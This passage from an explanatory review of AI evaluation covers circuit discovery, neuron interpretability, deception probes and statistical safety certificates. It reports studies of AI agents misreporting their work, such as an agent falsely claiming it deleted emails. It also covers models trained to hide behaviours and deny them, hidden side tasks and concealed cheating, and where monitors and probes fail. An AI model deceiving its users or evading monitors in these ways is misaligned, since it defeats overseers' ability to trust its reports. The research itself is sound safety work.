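A dictionary lists parts without showing which of them do a given job. To find the circuit for a task, researchers usually start with pairs of prompts that call for different answers. For subject–verb agreement, a pair might be "The book on the table", which calls for a singular verb, and "The books on the table", which calls for a plural one. The researchers run the model on the singular prompt but replace the activity on one connection with its value from the plural prompt. The more this changes the output, the higher the connection's importance score. They average each connection's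 scores over many pairs and keep the highest-scoring connections as the circuit.

They then test whether the circuit can do the job by itself. They fix every other connection at its value from the plural prompt and let only the circuit respond to the singular one. Let M be the probability of a singular verb minus that of a plural verb, and let Q be the change in M when the input goes from the plural prompt to the singular one. The circuit's faithfulness is

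$$\Phi=\frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}$$

Suppose M rises from −0.6 to 0.7 in the full model, a change of 1.3, and from −0.6 to 0.57 when only the circuit responds, a change of 1.17. The circuit's faithfulness is then 1.17/1.3 = 0.9, where 1 is perfect.

Testing every connection on every prompt takes a very large number of runs, so most researchers use edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP estimates all the scores at once from gradients, which measure how much a small change in each activation would change the output. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradients at several points between the two prompts.

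### Noise and rival explanations

One reason a circuit can fail to reappear is estimation noise. The scores come from a limited sample of prompts and an approximate method, so a connection that scores near the cut-off may be in the circuit on one run and not on the next. More prompts and better methods would reduce this noise.

The other is non-identifiability, which means that several explanations would fit equally well even with unlimited data. Suppose a model has two routes, either of which can choose the right verb alone. A circuit containing either route would reproduce the model's behaviour, and no number of prompts could show which is the real one. The two SAEs that divided a plane differently had the same problem.

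*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026; first released October 2025) measured how much circuits vary in practice. The study tested GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on subject–verb agreement, working out who receives something in a short story, and completing a date with a later year than the one in the prompt. It compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have 20 connections each and share 14, the index is 14/26, or 0.54.

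Exact scores for GPT-2 small, computed without any shortcut, varied a good deal from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The researchers then redrew the prompts at random 100 times from the same set and used EAP-IG to search for a circuit each time. Across the models and tasks, the average Jaccard index was 0.561, which means that circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. The circuits also gave a different answer from the full model 44% of the time on average, so some of the instability may reflect searches that never found a satisfactory circuit.

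Changing the method had even larger effects. On the date task, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet their answers differed from the full model's on similar shares of prompts, 20% and 19%. A researcher who ran only one version would have had no reason to suspect that a very different circuit performed about as well.

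Non-identifiability would produce rival circuits with equal scores, but Méloux and colleagues do not claim to have proved it. They measured instability, and better methods might remove some of it. They also treated all connections as equally important, so the circuits may share a stable core that the index understates.

They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 redrawn samples. This standard is much harder for small circuits to meet than for large ones. If one of six connections is replaced, the index falls to 5/7, or 0.71, whereas replacing one of 100 connections leaves it at 0.98. Many of the circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in the Llama model for the short-story task had fewer than ten connections.

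### Three sources of variation

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates three types of variation, which come from drawing new prompts of the same kind, rephrasing the prompts, and scoring one prompt at a time. They have different causes, and only some of the variation is noise.

Better scoring can reduce the variation between samples of prompts. EAP-IG moves the input from one prompt to the other in K equal steps and gives each step's gradient the same weight. But a connection's activity a may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. The method of Wu and colleagues, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the activity actually moved:

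$$I_{\text{EAP-IG}}=\frac{a^{K}-a^{0}}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{k}\qquad I_{\text{CEAP}}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{k}\left(a^{k+1}-a^{k}\right)$$

Suppose the activity rises by 0.9 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 1, and by 0.1 in the second, where it is 5. EAP-IG gives the connection a score of 3, the average gradient times the total rise. CEAP gives it 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5, or 1.4, which is the real change in the output if the gradient stays constant within each step. Wu and colleagues tested both methods on four models, using four samples of 1,000 prompts drawn from about 10,000. The circuits CEAP found in different samples overlapped as much as those EAP-IG found, or more.

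Rephrasing is a more serious problem, because the model itself seems to use different circuits for different wordings. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small, written in several templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. The researchers also found different circuits for different templates in the other tasks they examined. In one case, a circuit promoted plural verbs on one prompt, but when they patched it on another, the model favoured singular verbs.

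Méloux and colleagues had found paraphrasing less disruptive than redrawing the prompts, with an average Jaccard index of 0.799 compared with 0.561. The two results are not directly comparable. Méloux and colleagues looked for one circuit per set of prompts, which can average out differences between wordings, and they did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts. When a set mixes several templates, redrawing it also changes the mix, so some of the variation they attributed to sampling may come from wording.

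Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a few grammatical and pattern-matching tasks in small models, and larger models might rely on more general mechanisms. As a possible remedy, they tried models trained to have very few nonzero weights. The circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, so the added overlap does not clearly show that the models had merged their ways of doing the same task. Until someone shows otherwise, a claim about a circuit should specify the wordings it covers, just as a claim about refusals should specify the population of prompts.

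The variation between individual prompts is mostly harmless. Faithfulness divides by the full model's change in output, which is close to zero on some prompts. If a circuit misses the full model's change by 0.02, the error is 4% when that change is 0.5, but 2,000% when it is 0.001. Wu and colleagues found a prompt with an error about that large, although most prompts with the same template had low errors. The absolute error showed no such jump. The worst faithfulness score over all prompts may therefore come from a prompt on which the model's output hardly changed.

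### Back to neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs because a network's individual neurons, its basic units, seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread much of this evidence. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V-shaped outlines, because it also responds to V-shaped flames and foxes' faces.

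Cammarata argues that neurons acquire several meanings mainly by branching out. One neuron in a language model responded to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

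In 2023, Cammarata and others at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, but thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that this result is not comparable with the 90% figure. In a fairer comparison, which uses the same model, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The sampling error is only about 4 points, but the tools and the standard for success have also changed since 2023. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and he still sees several meanings in some of the examples. Nanda also doubts that understanding neurons one by one can guarantee a complete picture, because they may do something different in combination.

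Neurons have one clear advantage over SAE features for repeatability. They are fixed parts of the checkpoint, so two analysts who examine the same neuron on the same text will see the same activity, apart from rounding. The analysts don't need to train a dictionary, whose seed, size and type could affect the result.

The labels can still vary. An analyst, often with the help of a language model, has to decide what a neuron's examples have in common and whether an unusual example is a related branch or a separate meaning. The dispute between Cammarata and Nanda is partly about this decision, which could change the 90% figure even if the neurons stayed the same. Two teams could measure this variation by labelling the same sample independently and reporting how often they agree.

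Using neurons would not make circuits stable either. Méloux et al. and Wu et al. worked with connections between the model's own components, without any SAE, and still found different circuits. Changing the prompts, wording, comparison prompts or cut-offs would affect a circuit made of neurons in the same way. If a model has several routes to the same answer, labelling every neuron along them would make the routes easier to describe, but each would still validly explain the behaviour.

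Neurons also can't be matched by position across training runs, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the model's outputs unchanged. An analyst would have to match them by what they respond to, much as researchers match SAE features by direction. Chang and colleagues' work on jailbreaks suggests that such runs can differ in ways that matter for safety. But the studies of SAEs and circuits described here all kept the language model fixed, so they cannot show whether a second run of the same recipe would produce the same features, circuits or neurons.

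## Whether an internal reading tracks behaviour

Two analysts can agree on exactly how active a neuron is without knowing whether it affects what the model does. Researchers still need to show that an internal reading, like a test score, measures the property it is named after. Much of the evidence concerns linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to detect a property such as deception or a harmful request.

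### How a probe works

Google DeepMind has built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, define the simplest kind as follows:

$$f=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}w\cdot x_j,\qquad \text{flag the request if } \frac{1}{1+e^{-(f+b)}}>\tau$$

Here $x_j$ is the list of activations that one layer produces for fragment j of the request. Engineers collect requests labelled harmful or harmless, fit the weights w and the offset b so that the scores match the labels, and then choose the threshold τ. Suppose each list has only two numbers, the lists average (1.5, 0.5), w is (2, −1) and b is 0. Then f = 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the formula gives a score of 0.92. The probe would flag the request at a threshold of 0.9 but not at 0.95.

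Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the model has to compute anyway. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation needed to have a language model classify each request. But probes trained on short requests did badly on long ones, partly because they averaged scores across the text. If ten suspicious fragments score 5 each and all others score −1, the average is 2 in a text of 20 fragments and −0.94 in a text of 1,000. Probes that used the highest-scoring fragments instead of the average did better.

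### Correlation, causal effect and prediction

A probe that separates harmful from harmless requests shows that the model's activity carries information about harm, but not that the model uses this information when it refuses. Barez and colleagues note that researchers catalogued a great deal of such information between 2016 and 2019, and that they still need to think carefully about what its presence proves.

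To test for a causal effect, researchers intervene. In steering, they add a direction v to the activations h while the model is running:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α suppresses the direction. If refusals become more common as α rises, the direction can affect refusals. Researchers can also erase a concept from the activations and watch what changes. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) recommends this technique, among others, to outside evaluators.

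Both kinds of intervention can mislead. A strong push may produce activity that never occurs in normal use, so it shows what the model can be made to do but not necessarily what usually drives its behaviour. Erasing a direction may change nothing because other directions encode the same property. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained a probe for deceptive arguments, removed the direction it found, and repeated the process on what was left. They found about 20 directions that encoded deception in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two larger ones.

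Predicting behaviour in new situations is another standard. A falling barometer predicts a storm, although moving its needle would not cause one. In the same way, a probe can be a useful alarm even if what it reads does not cause the misconduct. A direction may also have a large effect when researchers push it but predict little in normal use, where other influences dominate. Explaining a refusal requires evidence of a causal effect, but a monitor only has to predict behaviour, as long as it can do so in situations its designers did not train it on.

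### A deception probe and its false alarms

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents report their own work honestly. The agents carried out everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment applications, under pressures such as an official-looking notice or a corrupted file. A judge model compared each agent's report with the record of its actions. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota without deleting any emails, but told the user it had deleted all the eligible ones. The judge found deception in 24.8% of that model's runs and in none of Claude Opus 5's.

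The researchers then trained a probe to detect explicit false claims. It had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 runs with such claims and 295 without. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It describes the ranking of cases at every possible threshold, but a working monitor has to use a particular one:

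| False alarms allowed per neutral turn | Runs with false claims that the probe caught | Honest 16-turn runs with at least one alarm | Share of flagged runs that contain a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) | 15% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) | 28% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) | 56% | 1.8% |

The first two columns come from the study. The others are a calculation for runs of 16 turns, the average length in the study, and assume that alarms on different turns are independent. If alarms cluster in the same runs, fewer honest runs would trigger one. The last column also assumes that 1% of runs contain a false claim. In general, if π is the share of runs with a false claim, T the share of those that the probe catches and F the share of honest runs that it flags, the share of flagged runs with a false claim is

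$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+(1-\pi)F}$$

At the 2% setting, 10,000 runs would include 100 with false claims. The probe would flag 57 of these, along with about 2,730 of the 9,900 honest runs. If 25% of runs contained false claims, which is close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate under pressure, about 41% of flagged runs would contain one. The same probe can therefore look much better in a test where misconduct is common than in ordinary use.

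A probe can still be useful when few of its alarms are true. Kramár and colleagues rely on their probe when its score is very high or very low and send the cases in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of requests to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either alone, although the error bars were wide.

Another limitation of the *AgentDecept* probe, not reflected in its AUROC, is that it read the activity of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while that model processed transcripts written by Gemini. It therefore cannot have detected anything in Gemini's own activity, and works more like a low-compute judge of the text. The probe also mainly detects false statements. Adding concealment and evasive wording to the target raised the number of positive runs only from 37 to 39, so the study provides almost no evidence about deception by omission. According to *Stress-Testing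 LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), developers often present a probe as a deception detector when they have effectively trained it to detect lies.

### What the training labels leave open

A probe can also learn something other than the property it is meant to detect. In an experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), the prompt gave a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model was supposed to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma-2-9B that lied to the rival every time, then fitted a truth probe using only conversations with the ally.

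On conversations with the rival, this probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for detecting the true bit. In every conversation with the ally, the true bit and the answer the model was supposed to give were identical, so the labels could not determine which of them the probe detected. With the rival, the two are opposites, so a probe that follows the expected answer ranks almost every case the wrong way round, and its AUROC for detecting that answer is 0.994. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth from the probe.

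When Jayabahu fitted a probe on conversations with both the ally and the rival, it scored 1.000 on the same test cases, so the information had been there all along. This second probe had about twice as many examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement. Because the prompt stated the bit, the probe may have decoded only a stored copy of it. Jayabahu therefore claims only that the truth could be decoded, not that the model believed it or used it.

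Testing a probe on more examples like its training examples would not have revealed the problem. In a similar game with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes correctly classified every held-out conversation with the ally. On the same conversations with a rival in place of the ally, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

### Transfer to new kinds of lie

Real deception may differ from a probe's training examples in much less obvious ways. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on one collection of lies and tested them on four others, including false claims to be human and denials of dangerous knowledge. A standard probe averaged an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Probes trained on part of each test collection averaged 0.93. The model's internal activity therefore contained enough information to separate lies from honest answers, but the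 standard probe had learned a way of reading it that failed on the other collections. On denials of dangerous knowledge, the standard probe scored 0.13 to 0.14, which means it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

Most of these lies came from prompts or artificial set-ups, but evaluators worry most about lies a model has learned in training. In the AISI study *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) produced 13 fine-tuned models that each had a hidden behaviour and denied it when asked. One had learned to treat the user as female. It translated "I went" into French with the feminine ending, but told the user it had no information about their gender. Such behaviour is evidence that the model has the information it denies having. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence of this kind for most earlier models trained to lie, so some tests may have scored lie detectors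 on models that were not lying.

They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed:

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A judge model that read the subject's written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. This comparison favours the judge, because the researchers had used that reasoning to select cases in which the subject clearly knew the truth.

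Part of the drop comes from thresholds. The first probe's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still ranked a random lie above a random honest answer about 75% of the time. But the researchers had set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary answers. If that rate still held, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean that the probe detected only about 5% of the lies. Simple errors can also produce a wrong threshold. An influential 2025 study reported that a probe detected at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the study's calibration code, and the figure fell to 73.2% when they corrected it.

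### Broader training data

Defenders of probes attribute many of these failures to narrow training data. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that training on a wider range of writing styles raised the average AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles absent from the training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) instead recommends matching each probe to a particular kind of deception. Across the 2,000 probes it compares, the design of the system prompts explained 70.6% of the differences in performance.

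The defenders' strongest evidence comes from *Telling FIBS*, by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), who collected 163,016 labelled transcripts from 28 sources and trained several types of probe, some of which combine activity from many layers and fragments. They tested the probes on agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's. After each action, they asked the agent a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", filled in "Yes" and "No" in turn, and compared the probe's scores for the two answers.

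The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of agent tasks and 0.980 on another, slightly above the 0.977 and 0.976 reached by the best language models that monitored the agents' actions without seeing their reasoning. But at a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the hidden task began than the main competing monitor did. The researchers set that threshold on the test data itself, so the rates could differ in a new setting. The agents were also following instructions to misbehave, and may differ internally from a model that misbehaves unprompted.

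Hollinsworth and colleagues also reused seven of AISI's fine-tuned models and added one of their own. Their probe separated false denials of a hidden goal from true ones with an AUROC of 0.904 to 0.997 on five of the eight models. It scored 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on the eighth, which was trained to do badly at mathematics.

The model they added shows how much a reading can depend on context. They trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. At a false alarm rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of its denials to business customers but only 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that with free users the model in some sense does not believe that it has the goal. They give a similar explanation for the poor result on the mathematics model, where the AUROC rose to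 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour.

This explanation is plausible, but without separate evidence of what the model believes, researchers could use it to excuse almost any missed lie. Even if it is correct, an auditor could still miss a hidden goal that becomes active only with certain users, because a probe can read the model correctly in every other setting without detecting that goal.

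### Random networks and simple baselines

According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Heap and colleagues showed in 2025 that automatic explanations of sparse autoencoder features can sound plausible even for a network with random weights. A random network still responds differently to different words, so a feature may fire consistently on one group of words and get a sensible label. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned a concept. A better test is to run the same procedure on a random network and count only what the trained network adds.

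The same control would be useful for newer tools, such as Anthropic's tool for translating Claude's internal activity into sentences. Anthropic says its techniques make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. Fluent sentences are easier to use than a list of features, but people are also more likely to believe them, so an evaluator needs to know how often the tool produces an equally suspicious sentence when nothing is wrong.

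Another useful control is to compare an internal method with a simpler one. Moustafa and colleagues found that probes on sparse autoencoder features did about as well as probes on the raw activations. Astral Codex Ten's guide to the field, *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, describes this as the general pattern for tasks such as lie detection. The features might still help a person understand what the probe has found, but that benefit needs a separate test.

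Even probes on raw activations do not always beat methods that ignore the model's internal activity. For the hidden-goal models, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This baseline had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. On the agent tasks, their best probes outperformed the baseline.

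Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has changed its approach partly for this reason. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes basing the work on proxy tasks on today's models, where researchers can test whether a method helps. Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the case studies that influenced the change.

### Interpretability in system cards and release decisions

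In 2025, interpretability work on Sonnet 4.5 gave Anthropic a reason to doubt a good behavioural result. In 2026, internal readings of its Mythos models pointed to an instance of concealed cheating and to unstated awareness of a test. The outputs alone would not have revealed either.

These findings changed how much trust the test scores deserved, but they did not supply corrected scores. Anthropic treated the findings as one source of evidence among several.

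Google DeepMind uses probes more directly, as a safeguard in a released product. Its research informed the misuse probes that now run in Gemini. These probes only have to flag suspicious requests, which is a narrower task than clearing a model for release, and engineers can measure their errors on labelled traffic. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

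Alignment training may change a model's behaviour only in some contexts. If so, a reassuring internal reading from one of those contexts would be weak evidence about behaviour in others. Interpretability would be more useful for deciding whether to release a model if it could show in advance where a trained trait stops applying, but that requires predicting what happens in new situations, which probes have often failed to do.

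### Claims that internal evidence can support

Developers can already support claims about how well a monitor works, such as the claim that a probe catches a given share of hidden side tasks at a given false alarm rate, in a named model and a described setting. Like claims about behaviour, these need representative cases, trustworthy labels and a threshold fixed before the test. Steering can support the claim that a direction affects a behaviour in the tested checkpoint, provided that equally large pushes in unrelated directions do not have the same effect.

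Internal evidence can also justify further investigation. Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that lie detectors can contribute to an audit alongside other tools, which they call the "weak hope" for these detectors. Even if a probe raises many false alarms, auditors can use it to decide which transcripts to read first.

Their "strong hope" is that a detector could support a claim about belief, such as that a model does not believe it has a certain goal, with at least 95% confidence. They conclude that current methods are far from this. Even a correct claim about belief might not show that the goal is absent, as the model with two kinds of customer illustrates. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the probe raises no alarm when the model denies it. If the probe catches 94% of false denials and flags 2% of true ones, the chance falls to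 about 0.7%. In a context where the probe catches only 2% of false denials, the chance stays at 10%. The auditor sees no alarm in either case, and at present has no dependable way to tell which case applies.

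## What a statistical certificate guarantees

A model that commits no violations in a test may still commit some in use. A statistical certificate puts an upper limit on how often violations happen in use, and states how often the method used to calculate that limit would be wrong. Both numbers follow from simple probability, but only under assumptions that model updates, attackers and new products can easily break.

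### Probabilistic specifications

The first step is to state the requirement as a rate. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, call such a requirement a probabilistic specification. One of their examples is that a model's response should be safe with a probability of at least 0.99 over a given distribution of harm-eliciting prompts. In terms of violations, the general form is

$$\Pr_{x\sim D,\;y\sim M(x)}\left[J(x,y)=1\right]<\theta$$

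Here D is the distribution of prompts, M is the model with its settings, J is a judge that returns 1 for a violation, and θ is the limit. Defining D requires deciding how often each topic comes up, not just listing the topics. A model that fails only on questions about poisons will have a high violation rate if half the prompts are about poisons, and a low one if one in a thousand is.

### From clean trials to an upper limit

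If a model's true violation rate is p and an evaluator draws n prompts independently from D, the chance that none of them leads to a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, the chance of 300 trials without a violation is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. An evaluator who certifies a rate "below 1%" only after 300 such trials therefore has less than a 5% chance of certifying a model whose true rate is 1% or higher.

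To find the limit for any number of clean trials, the evaluator sets this chance equal to α, the accepted risk of a wrongful certificate, and solves for the rate:

$$(1-\bar p)^n=\alpha\quad\Rightarrow\quad \bar p=1-\alpha^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}$$

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3, so the limit is roughly 3/n. This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound for zero failures, named after the statisticians who published the method in 1934. The last column below applies it to a service with a million requests a day, all similar to the test prompts:

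| Clean trials | Claim at 95% confidence | Violations a day that the claim allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Below 1% | Up to 10,000 |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% | Up to 1,000 |
| About 3,000,000 | Below one in a million | Up to 1 |

Three million trials equal three days of this service's traffic, and a judge would have to label every response. If the certificate covers only harmful requests, and these make up 1% of the traffic, the numbers of failures it allows are a hundred times smaller. Raising the confidence level takes comparatively few extra trials. For the claim "below 1%", 95% confidence requires 299 clean trials and 99% requires 459.

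If the test finds x violations, the limit is the rate that solves

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}\bar p^{\,k}(1-\bar p)^{n-k}=\alpha$$

One violation in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the violation rate from 1% to about 1.6%. AILuminate's top grade allows 12 violations in 12,000 prompts, but a result of 12 shows only that the model's violation rate is below 0.16% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would require six violations or fewer.

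Published limits also depend on the version of the formula. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which splits α between the two ends of an interval. For 300 clean trials, this version gives a limit of 1.2%.

The 95% confidence level describes the testing procedure, not the certified model. If developers submitted only models that exceeded the limit on violations, up to 5% would pass, and every certificate issued would be wrong. The evaluator also has to fix the number of trials in advance and count every attempt. Otherwise, a developer whose model violates the rule 1% of the time could run 20 fresh 300-prompt tests and have a 63% chance of getting at least one result with no violations to publish.

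### Certifying a system over described situations

Lumos is a programming language for writing specifications from which a computer can draw trials. To test long conversations, for example, an evaluator lists questions that might elicit harm and links the related ones. The program picks a question at random, follows links to two more, and asks the model all three in one conversation. A trial counts as safe only if the judge accepts all three replies. The program repeats this many times and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval.

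Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test two models that interpret images, with 200 simulated driving scenes for each specification. In one specification, the models had to judge whether a right turn was possible when the road was clear. With 95% confidence, Qwen2-VL-7B answers correctly in 78% to 88% of such scenes in clear weather, but in only 3% to 10% in heavy rain.

The paper calls the result in rain a critical safety risk, which is debatable. The answer key accepted only "yes", and in the paper's example of a failure, the model advised against turning because visibility was poor. The interval bounds how often the model disagrees with the key, and here disagreement may only mean that the model was overcautious. A result in clear weather is more worrying. When asked whether the car needed to stop, Llava-1.5-7B was right in only 19% to 30% of scenes, and in one it recommended driving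 on towards a visible barrier.

### Bounds for a single prompt

Sampling shows only the responses that happen to come up. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can instead calculate how likely a response is by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses this to bound the chance of an acceptable response to one prompt. Its program builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one. A fixed rule or classifier labels each completed response as acceptable or not.

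Suppose the program has found acceptable responses with a total probability of 70% and violations with a total of 15%. The remaining 15% is unresolved, so the chance of an acceptable response is between 70% and 85%. Given the labels, bounds calculated this way are certain no matter when the evaluator stops the search.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. They called a prompt risky if the chance of a violation was above 10%, and safe otherwise. On prompts likely to elicit toxic text, BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a method that found responses by random sampling, with less computation. On a test of insecure code, 120 to 161 of the 300 prompts remained undecided, depending on the model.

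The method can also support a claim about many prompts. The evaluator draws prompts at random, counts those that BEAVER proves risky and applies Clopper–Pearson to the count. In a test that combined requests for private email addresses with adversarial instructions, at least 42% of the prompts were risky for each of the five models, with 95% confidence.

BEAVER is better at proving large risks than at ruling out small ones. For Qwen3-4B on the toxicity test, the average lower and upper bounds on the chance of an acceptable response were 68.4% and 90.8%. To certify that violations occur less than 0.1% of the time, the program would have to resolve all but a thousandth of the probability. This is harder for longer responses because the tree grows quickly with length. The tests capped responses at 16 or 32 tokens (fragments of text). The method also needs the model's probabilities, which most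 outsiders cannot get for a commercial model.

Nazeri and colleagues search a similar tree for harmful responses only. They find a direction in the model's internal activity that separates harmful from harmless responses, and extend the branches where the activity points most strongly towards harm. The probabilities of the harmful responses they find add up to a lower bound on the chance of harm. If the direction separates the responses poorly, the search finds less of the harmful probability and the bound is lower, but it is still valid.

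One experiment tested Llama 3.2 3B with a request for the best ways to rob a bank. After generating about 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful response and put the chance of one between 0 and 10%. The search proved that this chance was at least 1.3 in a million at the same temperature. A service that received this prompt a million times a day would therefore produce at least one harmful response a day on average.

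Such a lower bound can disprove a claim that a model never gives a harmful answer. As Wadhwa and colleagues point out, it cannot show that a model is safe, because the true rate of harmful answers could be 5% even when the lower bound is one in a million. In several of the experiments, the judge was only a list of banned words, so the proof covers the appearance of those words and not harm in general.

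### Certifying the judge

Judges also make mistakes. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) fine-tuned five safety classifiers as judges and bounded the share of prompt–response pairs that each would mislabel. Evaluators usually test a finished judge on examples it has not seen. A PAC-Bayes bound ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") instead lets a developer use the same examples for training and certification, but it includes a penalty that grows with the complexity of what the judge learned.

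The penalty is necessary because a judge with many adjustable numbers can fit its training examples by luck. If L bits are enough to write down everything that fine-tuning changed, there are at most 2ᴸ possible results, and the bound has to allow for the luckiest of them. Lamb and colleagues use a tighter formula, but a simpler one shows the effect:

$$\text{true error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2+\ln(1/\beta)}{2n}}$$

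Here n is the number of examples and β is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong, which is 5% in the study. The study's most compact method can store its changes to the model in about 80 bits. The penalty is then 19 percentage points with 792 examples and 1 point with 300,000. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, can need two million bits. Its penalty then exceeds 100 points even with 300,000 examples, so the bound is useless.

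With 792 examples, the certified upper limits on the compact judges' error rates were 36% to 40%, although the judges mislabelled only 14% to 20% of test examples. With about 300,000 examples, the limits fell to 17% to 23%. On the small dataset, the LoRA judges had test errors of only 9% to 11% but no useful guarantee, so a buyer who chose the judge with the best certificate would get a less accurate one.

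The method helps most when labelled data are scarce. But in a comparison by Lamb and colleagues, holding back about 10% of the examples for an ordinary test gave a tighter bound on the two smallest datasets. On a dataset of 29,000 examples, holding back 1% was enough. A low certified error rate can also hide missed violations, as the judge's 90% agreement with people did in *PowerBench*.

### When the assumptions fail

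The formula for clean trials assumes that every trial is an independent random draw. Suppose an evaluator words each of 30 prompts in ten ways, and the ten versions of a prompt always pass or fail together. The 300 clean trials then count as 30, which support a failure rate "below 9.5%" instead of "below 1%". Software can also make trials depend on each other, so Chaudhary and colleagues require judges and other tools to keep no memory between trials and to behave the same way throughout.

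The model and its settings also have to stay the same. Retraining can give a model different weaknesses, and new settings can change its violation rate. When Chaudhary and colleagues sampled one response per prompt with default settings, Qwen-3-4B kept email addresses private in 94% to 99% of cases, but BEAVER's bounds on the model's full range of responses averaged 52% to 76%. For one of Nazeri and colleagues' prompts, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased the proven lower bound on the chance of harm about a trillionfold, from 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 4 × 10⁻⁷. The true chance may have changed by a different factor.

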